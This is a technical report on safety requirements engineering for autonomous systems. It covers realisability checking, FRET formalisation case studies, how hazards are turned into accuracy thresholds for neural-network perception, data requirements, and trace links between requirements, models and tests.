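Once requirements are written as formulas, software can check them for conflicts before anyone writes the program. The weaker check is for consistency, which means that at least one possible run satisfies all the requirements.

Realisability is more demanding. Pressburger defines a set as realisable if some system exists that satisfies it for every valid input from the environment. Here is a pair that passes the consistency check and fails this one:

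- A: whenever an obstacle is within 45 metres ahead, the computer commands braking within two ticks.
- B: the computer never commands braking while a lorry is less than 10 metres behind.

On an empty road, A and B both hold, so they are consistent. But if an obstacle appears ahead while a lorry follows closely for the next three ticks, A requires a brake command in one of those ticks and B forbids it in all of them. The program doesn't control the lorry, so no program can guarantee both. Each requirement is sensible by itself, and both come from the table of unsafe brake commands in the previous section.

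Pressburger shows the same fault in a set of autopilot requirements that Lockheed Martin published as a test problem. Under one requirement, the autopilot must change from its TRANSITION state to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. Under another, it must change from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. When both conditions hold, the autopilot would have to be in two states at once.

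A consistency check can miss faults of this kind in practice. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes a course in which student groups formalised the requirements on a system's components and proved three system-level safety requirements from them. The tool's consistency check missed an error. The researchers decided they also needed realisability checking, and they found problems with component requirements in two of their own large analyses.

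Requirements can be unrealisable even if no input makes them contradict each other. Suppose a warning light must come on exactly one tick before an obstacle comes near. After any drive, an observer could write down a pattern of lights that would have satisfied this, but no machine can produce that pattern during the drive, because it would need the next input in advance. Jackson and Zave ruled out requirements whose conditions refer to the future for this reason.

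For the check to work, an engineer has to tell the tool which variables are inputs and which are outputs. If someone marks the lorry's distance as an output by mistake, the tool will report that A and B are realisable, since a system that controlled the lorry could keep it away.

When the check fails, tools can isolate a minimal group of conflicting requirements, so engineers don't have to search the whole list. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) illustrates this with an arbiter, a device that shares one resource between two users. The arbiter must eventually grant every request from either user, but it must not give grants while a certain signal is off. If the signal stays off forever, a waiting user never gets a grant. Each user's rule conflicts with the signal rule, so there are two minimal conflicts, and engineers must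 resolve both.

They can weaken a requirement or add an assumption about the environment. In the car example, the team could give A priority over B and accept that a lorry may hit the car from behind. It could also assume that a close lorry and a near obstacle never occur together. Either change makes the pair realisable, but the assumption is false on any busy road. A tool can't tell the difference, because it takes the assumptions as given. (Contradictory assumptions are worse still, since they can make a proof succeed without saying anything about the system.)

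Nor can a realisability check reveal a hazard that the writers left out.

### The aircraft engine controller

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) applies FRET to the software that controls a civil aircraft engine. An industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases. The researchers met the company's engineers for an hour a month over ten months, with extra meetings when needed.

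They first translated the 14 sentences one for one. The results looked formal but contained little detail. The phrase "under sensor faults", for example, became a single true-or-false variable called `sensorfaults`, with no indication of what would make it true. The team then added 28 requirements with more detail, each linked to one of the originals, for a total of 42.

Most of the new detail came from conversation. "Control objectives" turned out to mean three quantities: how long the engine takes to settle at a new thrust, how far it overshoots, and how much error remains. The English requirements repeatedly used the phrase "while tracking pilot commands", but its precise meaning had been lost in the drafting. They also didn't specify when each requirement starts and stops applying. All 28 detailed requirements have an "until" clause that none of the 14 originals had. The researchers admit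 that they at first misunderstood some of the text.

The engineers at the company found the FRETISH versions much clearer than the English ones. Their opinion carries some weight because they had not used FRET before, but they were also partners in the project. The study shows that formalising the requirements exposed ambiguities, but not how many a careful reviewer would have found without the tool.

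FRETISH can't express "for every sensor", so the team used a naming convention instead. FRET records that a detailed requirement belongs to a more general one but doesn't check that meeting the detailed one would satisfy the general one. In their later review, Farrell and colleagues reported difficulty attaching the generated formulas to the company's model of the controller, apparently because of the model's size. The 42 requirements were precise enough to verify, but that doesn't show that the engine controller meets them.

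### What a finite run can settle

The wording of a requirement also determines what kind of evidence could ever settle it. A finite run can refute a safety property, as the eleventh visitor at the zoo turnstile did. Whether a finite run can confirm a requirement is a separate matter:

| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer never commands braking on a clear road | Yes | No |
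| The computer brakes within two ticks every time an obstacle comes near | Yes | No |
| The computer eventually reports a self-test | No | Yes |
| The computer eventually answers every request | No | No |
| The computer reports a self-test before any brake command | Yes | Yes |

The last row is convenient to check because a run can confirm the requirement as well as refute it. The run confirms it if the report comes before any brake command, whatever the computer does later, and refutes it if a brake command comes first.

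Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, turns this observation into a rule for people who write requirements. The paper concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. Its theorem on wording rests on these assumptions:

- The programs are deterministic, and their language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
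- The requirement judges a program only by behaviour that an observer can see.
- Every approval needs a finite piece of evidence, which a procedure that always stops can check.

Under these assumptions, a checkable method can approve all compliant programs and no others only if a finite record of events is enough to establish compliance and a machine can list the records that do so. The requirement "performs event E before any write" meets both conditions, but "never performs E" fails the first, because the next step after any finite record might be E.

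A finite record can show that a program performs E before any write on one given input, but not on all inputs, because it covers only finitely many. Rewording the requirement as "No write happens unless E has happened first" can also make compliance impossible to show, because a program that does nothing complies too, and no finite record can show that it will go on doing nothing.

The theorem rules out a checkable method that approves every safe program and no unsafe one. Some programs can still be proved never to perform E, such as a program with no instruction for it. The first assumption doesn't hold for a brake controller with a fixed amount of memory. For such systems an exact answer is possible in principle, though it may take far too long to compute.

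The rule is most useful for requirements that describe procedures. A team can confirm "The computer logs a passed brake test before the car first moves" from the log of a single journey. This requirement should not replace "the car never drives with failed brakes", because brakes can pass the test and fail ten minutes later. The prohibition has to stay on the list, and the team has to find other evidence for it.

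### Language models as drafters and checkers

Formalising a list by hand takes time. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) spent ten weeks formalising 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to get dressed. A specialist in the robot reviewed every sentence before the work began. Two researchers then wrote the FRETISH versions, and the specialist and a FRET expert both checked every result. This produced 117 distinct requirements. Some sentences had to be split, but more often several hazards had led to the same behaviour, worded differently in English.

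Each vague word required a decision. "Timely" became five ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. One sentence required the robot to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". This became a probability of at least 0.9, based on the specialist's experience of laboratory experiments, and FRET now has a field for such probabilities. The requirement therefore allows the robot to miss up to one potential collision in ten, which few readers would infer from the original wording.

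The specialist spent about ten hours clarifying unclear requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues did not systematically record the number of clarifications or how they changed the first drafts. The experiment therefore indicates how much time careful human translation takes, but not its error rate.

A language model can draft a formula in seconds, and it can also check a list of requirements for duplicates and contradictions. Chemo, Mordecai and Reich (2026), in *Foundational Analysis of Safety Engineering Requirements (SAFER)*, tested this kind of checking on 110 safety requirements for an autonomous drone, which included eight known duplicate pairs and nine known contradictory pairs. They had ChatGPT assign each requirement to a function of the drone, such as navigation, and then check the requirements for one function at a time.

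| Task | Known pairs | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, earlier prompt | 8 | 3 |
| Duplicates, revised prompt | 8 | 7 |
| Contradictions | 9 | 7, plus one false alarm |

Duplicate detection improved because the researchers told the model more precisely what a duplicate is. But they revised the prompt after seeing its failures on this list and then scored it on the same list, so the method would probably do worse than 7 out of 8 on a new list. The samples are also small, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 7 contradictions out of 9 runs from about 40 to 97 per cent.

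Grouping by function could also hide contradictions between requirements in different groups. If a team filed the obstacle rule under forward perception and the lorry rule under rear perception, nobody would ask the model to compare them. Under the earlier prompt, the model had missed duplicates because it had filed similar monitoring requirements under different functions.

A realisability checker can find a conflict among three or more requirements, while SAFER looks only at pairs. But unlike SAFER, it needs somebody to supply the formulas. Combining the two kinds of tool seems sensible. Chemo and colleagues describe ALICE, an earlier system that pairs formal logic with a language model and finds more of the real contradictions than a language model does alone. For their own system, they strongly advise human review, since an error in a safety requirement could lead to deaths.

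None of these figures measures translation, which means writing a formula with the right trigger, deadline and scope. A model could be good at spotting that two sentences contradict each other and still translate badly.

### Who approves the formula

Suppose a person or a language model translates the braking sentence like this:

G(brake → near)

The arrow in the formula points the wrong way, so the formula allows the car to brake only when an obstacle is near but never requires it to brake. A car that never brakes therefore complies. A proof tool would correctly confirm this at once, but the proof would be worthless as evidence that the car brakes for obstacles. It may be worse than having no proof, because the requirement would now be recorded as "verified".

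Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes between the soundness of a verifier and the faithfulness of a formalisation, both of which are needed. A verifier is sound if it never accepts something that violates the formula, and a formalisation is faithful if the formula captures the requirement. Soundness can be proved mathematically, but faithfulness can't, because it involves comparing the formula with an English sentence and what its author meant by it. Tan therefore treats approval of a formula as a decision that somebody records for a stated scope and version, not as proof that the formula is faithful.

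The engine study contains a possible example. In one of the company's test cases, a faulty sensor is off by at most R per cent, while the corresponding formula applies when the sensor is off by more than R, with no percentage. There may be a harmless explanation, and the company's engineers did check these requirements. But a verifier would use the formula as written, so its proof would cover deviations larger than R instead of the small ones in the test case.

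Approval requires a specialist in the system, who can judge whether the behaviour is intended, and a specialist in the notation, who can judge whether the formula describes that behaviour. The dressing-robot team had one of each check every requirement. If the formula comes from a safety goal, whoever is responsible for that goal should also sign, because a number such as 0.9 or 45 metres determines how much risk remains. A second language model is a poor substitute for any of these people. Kim and colleagues, cited by Tan, found in 2025 that the errors of more than 350 language models were substantially correlated, so two models may well agree on the same mistranslation.

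People who can't read temporal logic can still judge example runs. In one run, the obstacle comes within 45 metres, and the computer commands braking two ticks later and holds it until the car stops. In another, the computer releases the brakes after a single tick. A braking engineer would accept the first run and reject the second, but both satisfy the formula in the opening table, so the engineer's judgement reveals a fault in the formula. FRET makes this kind of review easier because it has a simulator and draws a timing diagram for each requirement.

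The person approving the formula should also check where its variables come from. In the braking requirement, obstacle_distance is the distance reported by the perception software, which may differ from the actual distance to the nearest object on the road. If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the reported distance never drops below 45, so the formula holds throughout the drive even when the car hits the pedestrian.

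## Turning a hazard into requirements for a learned component

A hazard analysis produces limits on what the vehicle does, such as how often per hour it may leave its lane. The people who train a neural network usually measure the share of test images it gets right, so someone must convert the first measure into the second. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that must identify every stop sign in a town early enough to stop comfortably. According to the paper, engineers rarely justify how they get from such a requirement to a required accuracy in a way that others can trace.

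*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the York guide by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), puts this conversion in the second of its six stages, after scoping and before data, training, verification and deployment. In its example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. That requirement would make sense for any technology, and the guide turns it into measurable limits for a model. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Positions must be accurate to within 5 pixels, and the model must recognise that a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. These numbers are illustrations, and the guide doesn't derive them from a tolerable risk.

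A general score can also hide dangerous errors. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 lowers the score as much as misreading it as 70, but only the second error makes the car exceed the limit. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway.

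### From the vehicle to the lane detector

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt the whole conversion from hazard to requirements for one function: keeping a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway at a constant 31 metres per second (about 70 mph). A neural network finds the lane markings in each frame of video from the car's camera, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

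| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | It stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The estimated offset may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
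| Network | Mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Recall is the share of real markings that the network reports, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. If the tracker is wrong by 0.66 metres and the controller follows it, 0.29 metres remain. The 0.94 seconds are expressed as 94 frames further down the chain, which suggests a camera that takes 100 frames a second. At that rate 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers 44 metres.

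Between perception and network, Shahbeigi and colleagues write requirements for the component as a whole. An EARS sentence would only oblige the detector to output the lane positions it has detected, and a detector that outputs wrong positions would comply. Their own template has more fields, shown here with invented entries for a pedestrian detector:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Context: the part of the operating conditions in which the requirement applies | Daylight, dry road |
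| Condition | An adult is within 40 metres |
| Metric | Error in the reported distance |
| Threshold | At most 2 metres |
| Number of inputs | Not exceeded for more than 10 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | 10⁻⁴ per encounter |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |

The number of inputs matters because a single bad frame rarely moves a car, but a second of bad frames can. The template extends FRET's, which had no place for probabilities until the extension described in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*. The last field, confidence, is the least settled. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain it both as how often the condition must hold, for example at least 90 per cent of the time, and as uncertainty about the requirement itself. The first meaning allows a system to break the rule a tenth of the time, which is a much weaker requirement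 than a strict rule for which testers have 90 per cent confidence.

The component can fail in four ways: it can miss a marking, report one where there is nothing, mistake another feature closer to the car for a marking, or mistake one further away for a marking. Shahbeigi and colleagues count only the first three among the most safety-critical errors, because they may make the car drift sideways or leave the road.

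### Checking the chain

Shahbeigi and colleagues have not published most of their derivation, so the checks below are this report's own arithmetic from the published figures.

Shahbeigi and colleagues base the accuracy requirement on a distinction between two kinds of failure. Systematic failures happen every time the network meets the same input, because it has a blind spot. They want developers to eliminate these, and the team must go back through the safety process if validation reveals any reproducible failure. Other failures persist for a while because neighbouring frames look alike. They model these with exponential growth, which they call conservative, where an initial failure probability P grows by 5 per cent from frame to frame. The cumulative probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that P must then be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973.

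The plainest reading of that model doesn't give 0.027. Growth of 5 per cent per frame over 143 frames multiplies P by 1.05¹⁴³, or about 1,070. If P started at 0.027, it would end at about 29, which can't be a probability. To end below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, P would have to start below about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

A different formula does reproduce the number. If the 143 growing probabilities are multiplied together, as for a run in which every frame is wrong, the condition is

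P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

and the solution is P < 0.027. This is probably the calculation behind the paper, but it has a fault. From the 76th frame on, the factors are greater than 1, and the last one is above 27. If they stop growing at 1, as probabilities must, the formula permits a P of about 0.24.

That would make the limit looser, but the mistake may still matter because the answer depends on the 5 per cent, for which the paper offers no evidence. In this model, a network with an error probability of 0.111 in one frame has an error probability of 0.117 in the next, even if it has just failed. At 100 frames a second, the car moves 31 centimetres between frames and the two pictures are almost the same, so the model is much less conservative than its name suggests.

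Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a figure of 0.973 but adopt 0.889, which raises the permitted error from 0.027 to 0.111, about four times as much. They say they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". That could be a good reason, since a tracker that bridges short gaps makes some errors harmless. But without figures for the mitigations, nobody can tell whether they justify a fourfold increase in permitted error or only a twofold one.

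The recall and precision limits are based on the stricter maximum of 0.027 for missed and false detections combined, but meeting them does not ensure that this maximum is met on an ordinary highway. In 1,000 frames that all show a marking, a recall of 0.910 allows 90 misses, whereas the 0.027 maximum would allow 27.

A second limit allows at most a 0.798 share of frames to have no detection, so that the tracker never has to extrapolate for 94 frames or more. This limit treats frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The growth formula that reproduces 0.027 would give about 0.08 instead. The chain therefore treats frames from the same camera as correlated for one limit and independent for the other.

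The 0.798 also covers frames where the network correctly reports nothing because the road has no marking. Even a perfect detector would violate the requirement on any 30-metre stretch where the paint has worn away. This part of the requirement is a domain assumption about road maintenance.

There is also a gap between the failure probability for a stretch of frames and the hourly limit. An hour at 100 frames a second contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each has a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hourly probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 300 times the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ that the perception requirement allows.

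The localisation requirement gives its limit in metres, but a mean squared error of distances is in square metres. If 0.66 means square metres, a detector that is always wrong by 0.81 metres passes, although the perception requirement allows only 0.66 metres. An average over a test set also can't limit a run of bad frames. If 9,800 of 10,000 frames are perfect and 200 in a row are wrong by 2 metres, the mean squared error is 0.08, far below the limit, even though the car has followed a wrong lane for two seconds.

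The paper's trace table shows none of these gaps. It links every network requirement to a higher-level requirement and a paragraph of justification. This is a short conference paper, and Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations to a longer one, which does not seem to be public. York's repository record of the short paper, last modified on 20 September 2025, showed no correction in February 2026. Until the longer paper is public, the case is more useful as a template for such a chain than as a source of thresholds.

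### Correlated errors

The most important number in the chain is the probability that a wrong frame is followed by another wrong one. The detectors in the following table all have an accuracy of 0.889 and differ only in this probability.

| Chance that the next frame is wrong too | Probability that 143 given frames are all wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.111 (frames are independent) | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 0.87 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
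| 0.95 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 1 (frames are fully correlated) | 0.111 |

If errors were independent between frames, the accuracy requirement would be very lax. A network that got 86 per cent of its frames wrong would still have a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of getting 143 in a row wrong. With full correlation, no realistic accuracy would be enough. A real camera lies somewhere in between, probably near the bottom of the table, because low sun or a dirty lens doesn't go away within a hundredth of a second.

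An accuracy figure alone therefore can't express the safety requirement. The team could add a limit on persistence, which in this simple model would be about 0.87. Or it could keep the requirement in terms of runs, as at the perception level, and test it on continuous video instead of shuffled images.

### An aircraft that warns its crew

Aviation engineers have the same conversion to make. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, begins by asking what a failure probability can mean for a neural network. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic: the same image always gets the same answer, right or wrong. The chance comes from the world, which presents some images more often than others. So the failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

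Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

where 1(x) is 1 if the network is wrong about input x and 0 otherwise. The same network has a different failure probability at a different airport.

Pai's example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft before it enters a restricted area. A network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing alert as a minor failure, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of which failures combine to cause another, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. With an average of two signs per flight, this leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

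At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise it (a rough calculation from the published figures). The network processes 12 images in this time, and a simple program confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, consecutive or not.

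The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability p, the binomial formula gives

Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is just met at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves some margin. In the vocabulary of machine learning, this is a recall of at least 0.9. He uses the same figures to estimate how many independent test images would be needed.

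The choice of formula affects how high a miss probability can be allowed. Dmitriev and colleagues, who analysed an earlier version of the system in 2024, used a Poisson distribution and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 with 5 detections needed. By the binomial formula, a system with those values would miss a sign with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective.

This derivation is much easier to check than the lane case, and its main numbers hold up. One of the ten requirements is doubtful. It limits the share of misses in each group of 12 images to 0.187, or at most two misses. A network that misses a tenth of images, which another requirement permits, would exceed that limit in about 11 per cent of groups even if its errors were independent.

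Pai admits that images from one approach aren't independent, but argues that he uses the formula only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify with real, correlated sequences. This defence works for his first requirement, which limits missed signs per taxi operation to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and so already covers whole sequences, but not for the limit of 0.1 per image. Suppose the network misses every sign that has a low sun behind it and no others, and that this happens in a tenth of approaches. The network meets the per-image limit exactly, so a team that tests only single images wouldn't notice that it misses all 12 images in each of those approaches. It therefore fails to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times as many as the objective allows.

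Pai also assumes that the scene contains nothing that resembles a "No Entry" sign, and he leaves false alarms for later work, so by his own account the requirements are too optimistic. And 2 × 10⁻⁴ is enough only because an attentive pilot is the main protection, so the number would not apply to a car with nobody watching the road.

### Partial specifications and human eyes

Both derivations count errors, so somebody must know the right answer for each image, but nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2019 that developers write a partial specification instead and use it at several stages of building the model. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, Salay and Czarnecki wanted a specification language that is formal, can accommodate uncertainty and suits its subject. In such a language, developers could describe a pedestrian as a wireframe with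 moving joints, which is closer to how people think of a body than a list of pixel values is.

A partial specification can state conditions that every correct answer must meet without specifying the correct answer. In the lane case, the left and right markings should be about 3.7 metres apart. If the network reports them 2.5 metres apart, at least one reported position is wrong, and a program can detect the error during the drive without identifying which. For pedestrians, a team could require that the network never report a person who is four metres tall or who moves ten metres between two frames.

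Rules like these miss any error that doesn't break them. For example, if the network shifts both markings half a metre to the left, the distance between them is still right. Similarly, a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every rule that applies only to reported pedestrians. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable, but they say it is hard to know when it is sufficient, and they expect monitoring in operation to cover the gaps.

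People can supply some of the missing definition. Hu, Marsso and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a vision system should cope with any change to an image that doesn't affect human performance, which Pai lists among earlier attempts to set reliability requirements. For example, a team might add artificial fog to photographs in ten steps and ask volunteers to point out the pedestrian. If the volunteers do as well at step six as on the clear photographs, the network must also keep its clear-weather performance up to step six. The team gets a threshold without defining "pedestrian" or "too foggy".

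Such a threshold determines where a requirement applies. The number of errors tolerable there must be set separately, because it depends on the hazard and on what the rest of the system can catch. Beyond step six, no requirement applies to the network, although the car may still be driving. Human drivers slow down in thick fog, so a requirement based on human eyesight also needs something like human caution elsewhere in the system.

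The required error rate can also be based on human performance. For software that screens X-rays for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues suggest in the AMLAS guide that true and false positive rates should take account of what human experts achieve and how closely a clinician will check the output. This is reasonable where the software takes over a job that people already do at an accepted level of risk. But the software and a human expert can make different errors even at the same error rate, and a clinician who trusts the software too much will not do the checking that justified a lenient threshold.

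### Requirements for the data

The training data determine whatever behaviour the written requirements leave unspecified, so under AMLAS, developers must also write requirements for the data that cover four properties.

Relevance means the data match the intended use. For a car, every image should come from a camera position like the one on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views. For a diagnostic tool in UK hospitals, the X-rays should come from the types of machine those hospitals use, since other machines leave different traces in the image.

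Completeness means that the data cover the range of conditions. One AMLAS example requires images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and on streets lit by lamps. The list doesn't include rain, so a data set could meet the requirement without any images of wet roads.

Accuracy concerns the labels. If a car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators need to know which point of the body counts as a person's position. The AMLAS example uses the part closest to the roadway. Even careful people label inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81 per cent of the time on average. The AMLAS guide cites a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled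 the labels by discussing their disagreements instead of by majority vote. When labels are this uncertain, a measured accuracy of 0.93 depends partly on how the data was labelled.

Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contain. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure had very high reported accuracy, but 93.6 per cent of its training data came from male patients, so nobody could assume it was as accurate for women. Balance also affects how to interpret a score. If 90 per cent of the test frames in the lane case show a marking, a program that always answers "marking" has an accuracy of 0.9 and meets the 0.889 requirement. It fails on precision, which is one reason to require more than one metric.

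Engineers find these requirements hard to write. For *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2024), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten specialists, eight from five companies and two from universities. They reported that teams select data in ways others can't follow, lack guidelines for measuring whether the data are varied enough, and get little help from safety standards. The interviews suggest that measuring the four AMLAS properties is harder than naming them, but ten interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are.

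Data requirements are also useful after training. If a requirement sets a minimum brightness for images, as in an example from Heyn and colleagues, a monitor in the car can check each camera image against that limit and raise an alarm when the image is too dark.

### Dividing up the operating conditions

A network that does well on average can still fail whenever it rains. AMLAS therefore requires robustness requirements as well as performance requirements, for example that the component must perform as required across a defined range of lighting and must recognise people in any pose. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues instead divide the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), such as "highway in sun" and "highway in rain", and list the PODs in which each performance requirement must hold. They start with one POD and change one attribute at a time until the PODs together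 cover the whole ODD.

A hypothetical example shows what this adds to the 0.889 requirement. Suppose the lane detector is wrong in 5 per cent of frames in sun and 60 per cent in rain, and it rains 10 per cent of the time. The overall error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, so the detector passes with an accuracy of 0.895. If it must reach 0.889 in each POD, it fails in rain. The overall error also depends on how often it rains. In a region where it rains 30 per cent of the time, the same detector has an error of 0.215.

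The team still needs a total for the vehicle's hourly failure rate, though. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method that estimates how likely the component is to fail in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. The method then weights the estimates by how often the situations are likely to occur and combines them into one figure for the component's contribution to risk. If the weather assumption is wrong, the team can change the weights and keep the estimates for each situation.

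The team also has to decide which attributes matter. Road surface belongs in the division because it affects lane detection, while air temperature may be irrelevant. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the team to record the attributes it leaves out, so that a reviewer can compare the PODs with the full ODD. If an omitted attribute turns out to affect the network, the team has to revise the PODs and the requirements attached to them.

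The number of subdivisions grows quickly. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) list what can degrade a car's camera, from a scratched lens to an unstable power supply. They sort the factors into five types, give each factor two or three states, and remove combinations that can't occur. This leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, 252 in total, each of which can become the context of a requirement. However, a scratched lens in poor light involves two types of factor, and combining all five grids would produce about 80 million situations. In this position paper, they leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work and do not test a network.

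Pai sees less need for a separate category of robustness. In conventional aircraft software, engineers treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. He suggests doing the same for networks by including unusual inputs and their probabilities in the ODD from the start. He proposes dividing the permitted error into a part for abnormal inputs and a part for everything else. In the taxiing example, a team could give 0.1 of the 0.124 to ordinary images that weren't in the training data and 0.024 to images with glare, dirt or damage. The team would then need to know how often these problems occur at the airports where the aircraft operates.

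## Tracing requirements to data, models and evidence

By the time a team has set thresholds for its learned component, it also has hazards, requirements at several levels, formulas, datasets, trained models and tests, often in different tools. Engineers record how these items relate using trace links. Each link connects two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it.

### Links, matrices and graphs

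Most projects use at least these kinds of link:

- "Derives from" connects a requirement to the hazard or higher-level requirement it came from.
- "Satisfies" connects a part of the system to a requirement it is meant to meet.
- "Is verified by" connects a requirement to the test, analysis or proof that checks it.

For example, the requirement that a car's computer must command braking within 0.1 seconds derives from the requirement to keep a safe distance. The brake control program satisfies the timing requirement, and a timing test verifies it. Engineers often enter the "satisfies" link when they design a part, long before anyone tests it, so the link may only mean that they intend the part to meet the requirement.

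Engineers can trace links forward from a hazard to check that it led to a requirement, that some part of the system is meant to satisfy the requirement, and that a test covers it. They can also trace backward from a piece of code to find out why it is there. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends tracing in both directions so that teams design and test everything the requirements call for and build nothing else.

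Tracing backward from the one-second braking pause in Uber's software would have led to the hazard of false alarms. Forward tracing starts from the listed hazards, so it misses any hazard that nobody listed.

The simplest way to store links is a matrix, with requirements as rows and tests as columns:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement A | ✓ | | |
| Requirement B | ✓ | ✓ | |
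| Requirement C | | | |

A matrix makes it easy to see when a requirement has no test or a test checks no listed requirement, but it covers only one relation between two kinds of item. If a team discovers wrong labels in a dataset, it needs to know which models it trained on that dataset, which test results came from those models, and which requirements rely on those results. With matrices, someone has to combine three tables to find out. In a graph, where the items are points and the links are lines between them, a program can follow the lines from the dataset to the requirements.

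### A small graph, before and after retraining

Here are the items in a graph for an invented pedestrian detector:

- Hazard H1: the car does not brake for a person in its path.
- Requirement R1: the detector finds at least 99 per cent of adults standing within 40 metres, in daylight on dry roads.
- Dataset D4: the fourth version of the training images.
- Model M3.1: the network that the team trained on D4.
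- Test T1: 1,000 approaches to standing dummies on a test track, in daylight on dry roads.
- Result E1: M3.1 detected the dummy in 994 of the 1,000 approaches.

Requirement R1 derives from H1, and two branches of the graph start at R1. One leads to dataset D4, which the team collected with R1 in mind, and then to model M3.1. The other leads to test T1. The branches meet at result E1, because each result is linked to both a test and the model tested.

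The team then adds 20,000 night-time images to make the detector work better at night. This produces dataset D5, and retraining the network produces model M3.2. Engineers call a link "suspect" when an item at one end has changed and nobody has yet checked whether the relation still holds.

| Link | After retraining |
|---|---|
| R1 derives from H1 | Unaffected, as long as the car's use and design stay the same |
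| The training data suit R1 | Suspect until someone has checked D5 against the data requirements |
| The model satisfies R1 | Suspect until M3.2 has passed the tests |
| R1 is verified by T1 | Unaffected, unless D5 contains recordings from T1 |
| E1 supports R1 | Still true of M3.1, but not evidence about M3.2 |

The condition on T1 is easy to violate, because the six approaches in which M3.1 missed the dummy are the kind of recording that engineers like to add to the training data. If they add these six, M3.2 may pass because it has learned those particular scenes.

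In conventional software, a change often has limited effects. If a programmer edits the function that controls a warning light, engineers can follow the calls in the code and may be able to show that the edit can't alter the brake timing. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a network. M3.2 might find more people at night but only 985 of the 1,000 dummies in daylight, which would violate R1 even though the team changed no daylight images. The team therefore has to repeat every test of the network's behaviour, including tests for conditions unrelated to the new data.

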